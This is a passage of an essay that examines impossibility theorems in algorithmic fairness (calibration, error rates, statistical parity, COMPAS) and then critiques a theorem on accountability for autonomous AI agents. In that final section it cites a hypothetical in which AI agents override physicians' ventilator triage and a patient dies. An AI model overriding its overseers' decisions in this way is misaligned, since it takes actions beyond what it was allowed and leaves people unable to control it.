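If the base rates were 30 points apart, the five-point tolerance would still limit the sum to about 33%. So the theorem is fragile when base rates are close and much less so when they are far apart, and telling which case applies requires knowing the base rates.

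### Replace calibration with something weaker

A tolerance keeps the same axiom but applies it less strictly. Another option is to replace the axiom with a weaker one. Calibration is an obvious candidate because it arguably requires both equal treatment of the groups and accurate scores. A tool that overstates everyone's risk by the same amount is inaccurate, but it does not obviously single out either group.

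Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) therefore study a weaker axiom in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Base Rate Tracking requires only that the average score differ from the base rate by the same amount, in the same direction, in every group. In one of their examples, two of the three people in one group have the outcome, and all three score 5/6. In the other group, one of the three people has the outcome, and all three score 1/2. Both average scores are 1/6 above the group's base rate, so Base Rate Tracking holds, although the scores are not calibrated.

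The contradiction persists. Stewart and colleagues prove that Base Rate Tracking and the two balance conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The equation above shows why. Base Rate Tracking requires *u*_A to equal *u*_B, so the two terms cancel even when they aren't zero. The contradiction therefore arises even if the averages are wrong, as long as they are wrong by the same amount in both groups.

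Eva had earlier suggested comparing ratios instead of differences. In the example, the average score is 1.25 times the base rate in one group and 1.5 times in the other, so the two versions lead to different conclusions about the same tool. Stewart and colleagues show that the ratio version also conflicts with the balance conditions.

A third way to weaken calibration is to require only that each score correspond to the same frequency of reoffending in both groups, whatever that frequency is. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) describes a tool that gives every reoffender a score of 80% and everyone else 75%. It meets this requirement and both balance conditions even though the groups' base rates differ. But the tool is a perfect predictor, since everyone it scores at 80% reoffends and no one it scores at 75% does.

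Nielsen and Stewart do find a weaker condition, Spanning, that removes the contradiction. It requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. This rules out a tool that scores every member of a group above 25% when only 25% reoffend, but little else. If we treat a yes-or-no label as a score of 1 or 0, any tool that uses both labels in each group meets this condition. Every tool in the table above satisfies Spanning and also has exactly equal error rates.

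They accept that Spanning is weak and offer it as one necessary condition among others, which seems fair. It still helps locate the conflict. Equal error rates are compatible with scores that merely fall on both sides of the base rate, but not with scores whose average follows it. A regulator who wants scores to reflect how common the outcome is in each group cannot avoid the theorem by choosing a weaker definition of calibration.

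### Equal selection rates

Regulators also combine equal error rates with statistical parity, which requires the tool to make positive predictions about the same share of each group. Auditors like statistical parity because they can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows when the two requirements conflict.

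Let TPR, the true positive rate, be 1 − FNR. A group's selection rate is then *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If the error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR − FPR).

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the tool picks people with and without the outcome at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection.

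Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants who seem likely to repay. Of the applicants, 6,000 are experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 are young workers, only a tenth of whom do. Preselecting 30% of each group at random satisfies both requirements but is useless. A better tool preselects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups, so it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank could bring both selection rates to 30% and still preselect 70% of those who would repay in each group, but then it would wrongly preselect 10% of the experienced workers who would not repay and 26% of the young ones who would not.

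For the tool in the earlier table with 10% error rates, the selection rates in groups A and B are 50% and 42%, a gap of 8 points. For the tool with an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 40%, they are 55% and 52%, a gap of 3 points. Under a five-point tolerance on selection rates, the less accurate tool therefore passes and the more accurate one fails, the reverse of the result for PPV. Because greater accuracy reduces the conflict over PPV but worsens the one over selection rates, it makes little sense to ask whether the fairness conflict is serious in general.

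According to Bargh and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a form of statistical parity for assessing risk profiling and does not explicitly mention error rates. Whether a tool passes or fails that test doesn't establish whether its error rates are equal across groups. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on the test.

This conflict also depends on the number of possible outcomes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) shows that with more than two outcomes, statistical parity and equal error rates can coexist under very specific conditions. Suppose patients are low, medium or high priority, and two groups have the same share of high-priority patients but different shares of low- and medium-priority patients. A tool that identifies high-priority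 patients well but cannot tell low from medium can meet both requirements and still be useful. But the conflict between equal error rates and sufficiency remains with more than two outcomes.

### Make the list of criteria longer

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can settle whether a tool is fair if the groups' data differ. They named the theorem after the Pokémon slogan about catching them all, because any such checklist misses some other criterion.

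In this framework, each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. Suppose everyone in one group scores 50%, while half of the other group score 20% and half score 80%. The average scores are equal, so the groups pass a checklist with only that criterion. Adding the share of people who score above 60% reveals the difference, but two other groups can match on both criteria and still differ elsewhere. In general, *m* criteria give *m* equations, and a group's shares must total 100%, which adds one more. If the data can take at least *m* + 2 values, there is always another way to distribute people that satisfies every equation. The argument doesn't depend on base rates, so it holds even when they are equal.

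The result is general largely because its notion of fairness is strong. Any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion, even if the difference is irrelevant to the decision. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They note that a finite list is enough when the data take few values, or when the regulator cares only about a limited family of criteria, such as all weighted combinations of a few recorded facts.

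Adding criteria to the list helps because it shrinks the largest difference that can remain hidden. In the COMPAS data, the difference left after two criteria was too small to measure, although these were the mathematically best two, not familiar ones such as equal false positive rates. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but checking is still worthwhile.

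They also connect the checklist to the older theorems. Suppose a checklist is long enough to guarantee one of three properties: (1) scores have the same distribution in both groups, (2) scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, or (3) each score means the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ between the groups, (1) and (2) hold together only if the score has no predictive value, (2) and (3) hold together only if it predicts every outcome perfectly, and (1) and (3) never hold together.

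### An accounting identity

So far each calculation has fixed some criteria and measured the damage to another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put the damage to all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions into one sum. They assume that the scores are calibrated for the whole population, though perhaps not within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome they prove that

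imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × (group A's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences in average score between people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in outcome between people with the same score. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget. If the unfairness on the left is zero, either the MSE is zero or the base rates are equal, which is the exact theorem again.

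We can apply this to the two tools. Group A contains 56% of the reoffenders (150 of 270) and 45% of the other people (150 of 330), a difference of about 0.10. To turn the labels into scores, we give each person the reoffending rate of everyone with the same label. The MSE is then 0.090 for the tool with 10% error rates and 0.225 for the other, so the budgets are 0.009 and 0.023. Each tool has equal error rates across the groups, so its whole budget comes from miscalibration. If a designer equalised the PPVs and the reoffending rates of people labelled low risk without changing the MSE, the same total would come from unequal error rates instead.

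By this identity, a less accurate tool has more total unfairness to distribute, though designers often describe fairness as something they gain by giving up accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin trained several kinds of model on the COMPAS data with varying numbers of features, and total unfairness fell with the MSE, as the identity predicts. They also tried standard methods for making models fairer. Most reduced one form of unfairness and increased another, and the methods that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

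Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, which is right for the quantities in the identity but easy to overstate. The identity doesn't include statistical parity, and in the example above the gap in selection rates grew with accuracy. The sum is also signed, so unfairness to group A at one score can cancel unfairness to group B at another. The weights are small wherever one group is rare, so a tool can treat a small minority badly while adding little to the total. Elzayn and Goldin are clear that the identity doesn't show which distribution of unfairness is ethically acceptable.

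The identity also has a general form for outcomes that are amounts, and there the impossibility can disappear. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each borrower will repay, and all shares from 0 to 100% are equally common. The lender's data reveal only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so the tool predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for those who won't. Suppose also that group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, with no further pattern within either half. Then:

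- Borrowers with a prediction of 75% repay 75% on average in both groups, and the same holds at 25%, so the tool is calibrated within groups.
- Any two borrowers who repay the same share get the same prediction, so the balance conditions hold at every level of repayment.
- Group A repays 70% on average and group B 30%, and the predictions are far from perfect.

The tool avoids the impossibility because the groups differ only in how their members are split between the two halves, and it always predicts the correct half. With a yes-or-no outcome, that would be perfect prediction. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility returns if two conditions are added. Group A's share must move in only one direction as the outcome increases, and the average prediction must never change faster than the outcome. The lender's tool breaks the second condition because its prediction jumps by 50 points at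 the halfway mark.

The link with accuracy also weakens, and a more accurate tool for predicting amounts can have a larger budget. The example is artificial, and many real tools may meet the two extra conditions. But anyone who invokes the fairness theorems against a tool that predicts costs or repayments has to show that the tool meets them.

### What a regulator can do with the answer

If a theorem is fragile, a developer cannot cite it alone as a reason for failing to comply. For two groups with base rates of 50% and 40%, a regulator could require equal error rates and PPVs within five points of each other. The exact theorem does not rule this out, and the rule in effect requires a more accurate tool. A developer who says the rule is impossible to meet should have to give the base rates and show how accurate a tool the available data allow. The regulator also needs to set tolerances carefully,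 because a loose tolerance can admit a tool that does not distinguish between people at all, and a tolerance on only one label can allow a large difference on the other.

If the theorem is robust, redrafting the definition won't help, and the regulator has to make a choice. When base rates are far apart and the tool is mediocre, the requirements remain incompatible even with a modest tolerance or a looser definition of calibration. The regulator can drop a requirement, apply the requirements to different outputs as Reich and Vijaykumar do, or try to change the conditions that make the base rates differ.

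## Ask whether each axiom is something governance should require

Suppose the rule-maker in the toy theorem chose a cap of 30% because it was a round number. Raising it to 33⅓% removes the contradiction, and nobody has grounds to complain. But if the cap protects junior staff from taking the blame for other people's decisions, raising it may wrong them, and the rule-maker faces a dilemma. A theorem reveals a moral or legal dilemma only if we have a moral or legal reason to satisfy every axiom. The proof can't establish that we do, since it is the same in both cases.

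One way to check an axiom is to ask whom a system wrongs by breaking it, and how. Writers on fairness often adopt an axiom just because it is intuitively appealing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) grants that formal fairness criteria have "considerable intuitive appeal" but argues that they have deep statistical limitations.

Equal selection rates are a good example. Among the mortgage applicants in the previous section, a third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones would repay on time. A bank that predicted this perfectly and preselected exactly those people would break the axiom, because the two groups' selection rates would differ, even though every applicant who would repay gets through. Young workers may well have a complaint about whatever makes repayment harder for them, but it is hard to name anyone wronged by the bank's predictions.

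### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests that most of the criteria that conflict in the fairness theorems are not requirements of fairness. To support this, Hedden describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and checks which criteria it violates. Hedden also quotes several scholars who draw a different conclusion from the theorems, that race neutrality is unattainable.

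Everyone in a population gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 75% and 8 have coins labelled 12.5%. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 60% and 10 have coins labelled 40%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

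- **Room A:** the predictor predicts heads for 12 people and is right about 9. Of the 8 for whom it predicts tails, 1 gets heads.
- **Room B:** it predicts heads for 10 people and is right about 6. Of the 10 for whom it predicts tails, 4 get heads.

Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, so the theorems of 2016–2017 don't even apply. But almost nothing else matches:

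| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people with a prediction of heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31.25% | 48% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature. The predictor violates ten of them and satisfies only calibration within groups.

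The differences arise because room A has clearer cases. A coin with a 12.5% chance of heads is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance, so people in room B who get tails are more likely to have received a wrong prediction. But the room itself didn't affect their scores, because anyone with the same coin in room A would have received the same score. A designer could equalise the average scores by giving everyone 50%, but that would mean ignoring the labels.

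One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a fair predictor must always have equal error rates. Hedden is careful about extending the argument further, noting that race, unlike a room number, has a history of oppression behind it and affects the facts a tool uses. Hedden also accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness.

### Replies to the coin example

Hedden answers the obvious objection that nobody has anything at stake in a coin prediction by adding prizes that depend on the predictions. He seems right that even then, nobody does worse because of their room.

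Hertweck (2023) gives a more serious reply in *People are not coins*, which summarises an argument made with three colleagues. Someone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a machine learning tool has to score a person by predicting what they will do from data about other people. Hertweck accepts that Hedden's argument is correct but denies that it covers most tools in use.

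Hedden does extend the example to predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan. But the extension assumes that each person's score is that person's own true probability. Calibration within groups doesn't guarantee this, as a change to the example shows. Make both rooms five times as large, so that each has 100 people, and suppose that room B really has the same coins as room A: 60 with a 75% chance of heads and 40 with a 12.5% chance. Whoever labelled room B's coins sorted them badly into two batches of 50 and wrote the batch average on every coin:

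- The first batch has 38 of the 75% coins and 12 of the others. Thirty land heads, so the label is 60%.
- The second batch has 22 of the 75% coins and 28 of the others. Twenty land heads, so the label is 40%.

Every figure in the table stays the same, and the scores are still calibrated within each room. But 12 people with 12.5% coins now receive a prediction of heads, which nobody with such a coin receives in room A, and 22 people with 75% coins receive a prediction of tails. These 34 people do have a complaint about their room. The same statistics can therefore come from a predictor that treats nobody unfairly or from one that misjudges a third of room B because of careless labelling.

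Real tools can have the second problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Grant makes the related point that a reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood may have few ways to show a lender that they differ from their neighbours. In both cases we can say who has a complaint and why, but only if we know how the scores came about, which the error rates alone don't reveal.

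### The case for equal error rates

The obvious victim in ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS was the defendant who would not have reoffended but got a high score. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) makes the case for looking at errors, arguing that predictive parity concerns what a judge ought to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does.

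A judge who acts on a prediction must weigh unnecessary detentions against missed reoffenders, and fairness requires giving them the same relative weight for Black and white defendants. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, but about three for every four among white defendants. The difference makes it look as if someone considered a false positive less serious when the defendant was Black.

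That inference isn't reliable, though. In Hedden's example, the same 50% cutoff applies to everyone, yet room A has three false positives and one false negative, while room B has four of each. Differences in base rates also affect the ratio. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

If unequal error rates are only a warning sign of unfairness, a proof that some warning sign must always appear means that some of the warnings will be false, not that every tool is unfair.

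There is also an argument for deliberately making error rates unequal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Long holds that fairness requires valuing the risk and harm of errors equally. On this view, if an unnecessarily high bail does more damage to people in a poorer group, a court should set a different cutoff for that group. The axiom that treats every false positive alike would then conflict with the concern that motivated it.

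### The case for calibration

The bank in the first section gave city and country borrowers the same 30% risk score, but 40% of the city borrowers defaulted and only 20% of the country borrowers did. If the bank sets interest rates by score, the country borrowers pay for a risk they don't pose. Hedden defends calibration on similar grounds. When a tool isn't calibrated within groups, the same score indicates a different risk depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden adds that fairness may require only that people with the same score have the same frequency of outcomes in every group, with accuracy as a separate reason for wanting that frequency to match the score.

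So calibration does better on our test than equal selection rates do, but it also has problems. Hu argues that a tool calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other grouping unless it is perfectly accurate. In the relabelled room B, the 60% score is right for the room as a whole but wrong for all 50 people who have it, so it would help them little that the score "means the same" in both rooms.

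*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether calibration is necessary. We don't normally think that an employer's assessments of job applicants are unfairly biased merely because they are not calibrated across groups, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should be different. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the interests of decision-makers, such as profits, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. Calibration is open to this suspicion. A bank wants accurate scores because bad ones lose it money, and it would want them even if nobody had a complaint about fairness.

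Calibration can also conflict with the requirement that a tool not use group membership, which has strong legal appeal. In another of Hedden's coin examples, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. If the rooms are the same size, a predictor that ignores room membership can do no better than give everyone 20%, which is too high for room A and too low for room B. To be calibrated within each room, the predictor has to use room membership. Hedden would sooner give up the ban on using group membership than give up calibration. Hellman likewise regrets the common assumption that anti-discrimination law forbids racial classifications in every context, because that assumption keeps designers from making tools as fair and accurate as they could.

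### Separating predictions from decisions

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a prediction and the decision based on it as the same thing. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that each needs its own standard. In one example, a bank's model estimates that Alice, who earns $35,000 a year and has never paid late, has a 14.8% chance of defaulting. Under a separate rule, the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance is below 30%. The estimate could be biased, or the rule could distribute loans unjustly, and either fault can occur without the other.

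Beigang illustrates this with two employers. One wrongly believes that women can't work hard, but still hires a woman because the man competing with her has much weaker qualifications. The belief is biased, though the outcome is fine. The other prefers to hire the children of long-serving employees, correctly predicting that they will be more productive because they learn the company's ways faster. Few non-Christian applicants have such parents, because many are children of recent immigrants. This employer's beliefs are accurate, but equally talented people have unequal chances of a job.

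An axiom about predictions and an axiom about decisions can often both hold. A lender can keep its scores calibrated and still choose cutoffs that distribute loans justly. Reich and Vijaykumar similarly combined calibrated scores with equal error rates for labels. But separating predictions from decisions doesn't by itself settle the COMPAS dispute, because predictive parity and equal error rates are both standards for predictions in that case.

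### Comparing people who are alike

To address that conflict, Beigang proposed in 2023 comparing only people who are similar in every respect except the protected trait, such as race. Suppose groups A and B have 300 people each and base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, as before. In both groups, 80% of people with many prior arrests reoffend and 20% of people with few do. A tool flags everyone with many prior arrests, which is 150 people in group A and 100 in group B.

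| | Group A | Group B | Either group after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many arrests / few arrests | 150 / 150 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 150 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 33% | 27% |

Before matching, the tool has equal PPVs and unequal error rates, as we would expect from the theorem. To match the groups, we keep 100 people with many arrests and 150 people with few arrests from each group. The base rates are now equal, so the theorem no longer applies, and all three of its axioms hold. The original gap in error rates came entirely from the groups' different mixes of arrest records. On Beigang's view, the tool treats nobody differently because of their group.

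The result of matching depends on which differences we accept as relevant. If the police arrest members of group A more readily, the same arrest record doesn't reflect the same behavior in both groups, so matching on arrests hides the unfairness we are looking for. Some philosophers go further and argue that income or police attention is part of what race is, so no one can vary race while holding those things fixed. Matching can also fail because there are no matches, as in Hedden's original example, where nobody in room A has the same coin as anybody in room B.

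Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried the idea on the Broward County data. For defendants facing battery charges, they deleted records until the Black and white defendants had the same mix of sexes, age bands and prior records. The gap in false positive rates fell from 16 percentage points to 11, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 20 to 13. For theft charges, they added duplicate records instead. The false positive gap fell from 16 points to 9, and the false negative gap fell from 13 to 8.

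Honenberger and colleagues measured the conflict as the sum of those two gaps minus the gap in PPV. The conflict fell by about 28% for battery and by half for theft, but Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every dataset they examined. Matching defendants in pairs, the closest form of matching, reduced the conflict most. It also produced a very different population, in which half the defendants had no prior record, compared with 29% in the full data. They advise against using paired matching.

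These results don't refute Beigang, whose claim is about perfectly matched groups. The categories were coarse, and one covered everyone with more than one prior offence, so the remaining gaps could come from imperfect matching or from bias in COMPAS. But anyone who uses matching to dismiss the theorem for a real tool would have to show that the matched groups are alike, and the COMPAS test shows how hard that is. Matching on prior records will also understate unfairness if racial profiling affected those records, as Honenberger and colleagues point out.

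### Is the algorithm the right thing to assess?

All the proposals so far look for fairness in a tool's predictions or in rules for using them. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025, published in a 2026 collection), Narayanan argues that this is effectively a category error and proposes instead to assess the whole system, including the institution that uses the tool and the people it affects.

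Narayanan points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be debatable whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed. Stevenson and Mayson, whom Narayanan cites, surveyed people on whether they would rather spend time in jail or be the victim of a crime, and concluded that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, courts wrong the people they detain on the basis of these tools, whatever the error rates in each group.

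Hiring tools are another example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product works. One tool that rates applicants on video gave much higher scores when testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the same recording. A tool that scored people at random would have equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups, but it would put every applicant through a pointless assessment. Comparing groups of applicants for the same job also can't show that employers mostly use such tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres.

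Even when a disparity exists, the tool may not be its source. After Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, the two groups gained by similar amounts.

Narayanan is right that equal error rates would cure none of this, but that doesn't make error rates the wrong thing to assess. If a judge detains everyone with a high score, the tool's false positive rate is the share of harmless defendants who go to jail, so it describes how the court treats people. If judges often depart from the scores, we can assess the same rate in their decisions, although it is harder to measure because nobody sees what a detained person would have done. Assessing the whole institution brings in harms that the theorems omit, but Chouldechova's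 identity still applies to the judges' decisions.

Narayanan also concedes that findings of bias have sometimes led to improvements. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against one gender, and British police changed a tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook that Narayanan co-wrote, treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that can alert us to discrimination, never as constraints to satisfy. This is close to Hellman's position, and it still gives error rates a limited role.

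### The same axiom in different uses

Whether governance should require an axiom often depends on what happens to the people involved. Base Rate Tracking, the weakened form of calibration from the previous section, rests on an intuition that Eva considers natural, that it is unfair to rate two groups the same when one really is riskier. But airports screen every passenger's bags although passengers differ in risk, and many people regard this as a model of fairness. Low-risk passengers lose a few minutes, like everyone else. If a lender ignored the same kind of difference, its low-risk customers would pay too much interest for years. An airport therefore has no reason to worry about the theorem on Base Rate Tracking, even though the theorem still holds when its axioms are weakened considerably.

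The same goes for the three axioms in Chouldechova's theorem. The earlier tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 47% in group A and 31% in group B. Suppose a court offers job training to everyone the tool flags. The false positives are people who receive training they didn't need, so as long as there are enough places, the unequal false positive rates don't clearly wrong anyone. People who needed training and missed it do have a serious complaint, but the tool misses them equally often in both groups. The court can therefore give up equal false positive rates and keep the other two axioms without facing a dilemma.

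If the court instead detains everyone flagged, each axiom has someone to speak for it:

- **Equal false positive rates:** harmless people in group A are more likely to go to jail than harmless people in group B.
- **Equal PPV:** if the PPVs differed, the court would be detaining members of one group on weaker evidence.
- **Equal false negative rates:** a missed reoffender goes free, so the complaint belongs mainly to the victims of later crimes. Reoffenders in the other group could also object that the court was stricter with them.

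These complaints are not equally strong. The first is weaker if the groups differ only in how many clear cases they contain, as in Hedden's rooms, and stronger if the tool relies on records distorted by unfair policing. But none is clearly baseless, so a court that uses the tool for detention can't dismiss the theorem by saying its axioms don't matter.

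## Look for assumptions inside the definitions: a theorem about accountability

Most people would agree that nobody should answer for what they could not foresee. But using this principle in a theorem requires a mathematical definition of "foresee", and that definition may include a requirement that few people would accept. So a reader who finds an axiom appealing still has to check the definitions inside it. This rarely takes advanced mathematics. It is usually enough to apply the definitions to a few simple cases where the right answer is obvious.

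*The Accountability Horizon* contains a good theorem to practise on. Tibebu and Shemtaga set out to prove that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no rule can legitimately divide responsibility among individuals. Their opening example is a hospital where AI agents reallocate ventilators, overriding the physicians' triage protocol, and a patient dies. The physicians did not make the decision, and the developer could not have foreseen that particular death.

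### The four axioms

The theorem concerns a group of people and AI agents who jointly produce outcomes. Someone sorts the possible outcomes into types, such as "the patient dies" and "the patient recovers", and a rule gives each member of the group a share of the responsibility for each type. The rule has to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a member has a share only if their action changes the probability of the outcome.
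- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum, such as 5%.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga say they kept these axioms weak on purpose, because a theorem is stronger when it assumes less. They also acknowledge that the other three axioms produce the contradiction without Non-Vacuity. In a group of eight, Completeness already guarantees that somebody has at least 12.5%, so Non-Vacuity matters only if it sets a higher minimum.

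### Autonomy, feedback and the threshold

The theorem applies when AI agents exceed a certain level of compound autonomy, which is executive autonomy multiplied by epistemic autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent takes an action outside the set its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once we know the supervisor's beliefs. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs fully determine the agent's and 1 if the two are unrelated. In a hospital example, a diagnostic model has an executive autonomy of 0.30 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85, so its compound autonomy is 0.255. Compound autonomy doesn't depend on how far an agent's goals diverge from its supervisor's.

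The group must also contain a feedback cycle that includes both people and AI agents. In the hospital, the diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, the recommender advises a physician, and the physician sends updates back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that accountability is possible at any level of autonomy if influence runs in only one direction.

Let |*C*| be the number of members in the smallest such cycle, and let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a cycle of this kind. The proof then goes as follows:

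1. Some type of outcome depends only on the members of the smallest cycle.
2. By Attributability, nobody outside the cycle has a share of the responsibility for it.
3. No member of the cycle can give this outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. (This is Lemma 1.)
4. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share exceeds 1 − Λ, so the shares total at most |*C*| × (1 − Λ).
5. By Completeness, the shares total 1.
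6. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|*C*|, the total in line 4 is less than 1, which contradicts line 5.

The threshold 1 − 1/|*C*| is the "Accountability Horizon" of the title. Lines 4 to 6 repeat the toy theorem from the first section, with |*C*| people, a cap of 1 − Λ on each person and a required total of 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the formula to an invented trading firm with ten human traders and compliance officers and eight AI trading agents. The smallest mixed cycle has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. They then raise the agents' autonomy step by step:

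| Compound autonomy (Λ) | Cap on each share | Most that three shares can total | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 37.9% | 113.7% | None |
| 0.667 | 33.3% | 100% | None |
| 0.700 | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.867 | 13.3% | 39.9% | 60.1% |

The firm starts just below the threshold. At 0.700, which the paper describes as a near-future system, the numbers are exactly those of the toy theorem. The hospital, with Λ at 0.175, is far below the threshold.

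The formula gives larger cycles higher thresholds, such as 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten. Suppose the firm at 0.700 adds a compliance officer to its three-member cycle and has no other cycle of three or fewer members. Four shares of 30% can total 120%, so the problem disappears, which is odd because nobody understands the trading any better.

### Try a case that should be easy

A good way to test a set of axioms is to apply them, with numbers, to the simplest system they are supposed to permit. Suppose an AI tool recommends a treatment, a physician approves it, and the treatment harms 10% of patients. The tool and the physician both have this risk figure, and either could have prevented the harm by choosing differently. There is no feedback between them, so under the rule about one-way influence, a legitimate division of responsibility should exist.

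Given what each member did and knew, the probability of harm was 10%, so the Foreseeability Bound caps each of the two shares at 10%. The shares can therefore total at most 20%, but Completeness requires them to total 100%.

The axioms conflict even without AI, autonomous agents or feedback cycles. If a surgeon working alone performs an operation with a 10% risk of death, the surgeon can bear at most 10% of the responsibility when a patient dies.

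The trouble comes from defining foreseeability as the probability of the outcome. Normally, someone foresees a harm if they realise it might happen, so the surgeon who warned the patient about a 10% risk of death did foresee it. On the formal definition, the surgeon's foresight was only 10%, and studying the general risk more carefully would not raise it. A company that knowingly exposes 1,000 people to a 1% risk of harm should expect to hurt about ten of them, but on this definition each manager could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for each victim.

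Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom with the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that people have a duty to do only what they can do. This principle supports excusing someone who could not have avoided the harm, but the surgeon could have avoided it completely by not operating.

### Count the outcome types

A second check requires only addition. If we hold fixed what each member of the group did and knew, each member's probabilities for the different outcome types must total 100%, because exactly one type will occur.

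Suppose the physician and the AI tool face three types of outcome: no harm, minor harm and serious harm. Each has 100 percentage points of probability spread over these types, for a total of 200. Completeness requires 100 points of responsibility for each type, or 300 in all. Since neither member's share of responsibility for a type can exceed its probability for that type, at least one type must get less than 100 points, however the probabilities are spread.

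The same argument works whenever there are more outcome types than members. The hospital in the worked example has five physicians and three AI agents, so the axioms conflict once someone distinguishes nine types of outcome. The result is a valid impossibility theorem that is shorter than the original and doesn't involve autonomy.

How outcomes are divided into types can look like an administrative choice, but it can determine whether accountability is possible by this standard. A hospital that splits "serious harm" into "stroke" and "heart attack" may make accountability impossible, even though nobody's actions or knowledge have changed. Having few types doesn't guarantee accountability either, since the physician and the tool fail the standard with only two.

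### Add a bystander

The theorem also assumes that a member can give an outcome a non-zero probability if and only if they can affect it. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this faithfulness and describe it as a standard assumption in causal inference. But the standard faithfulness assumption is roughly that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. It doesn't rule out people knowing about events they can't influence.

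Suppose one of the other physicians knows that the treatment harms 10% of patients but has no part in the decision. Faithfulness fails because this physician gives the harm a probability of 10% and has no effect on it. For faithfulness to hold at the trading firm, all 15 members outside the smallest cycle would have to be certain that the outcome in line 1 of the proof could never happen.

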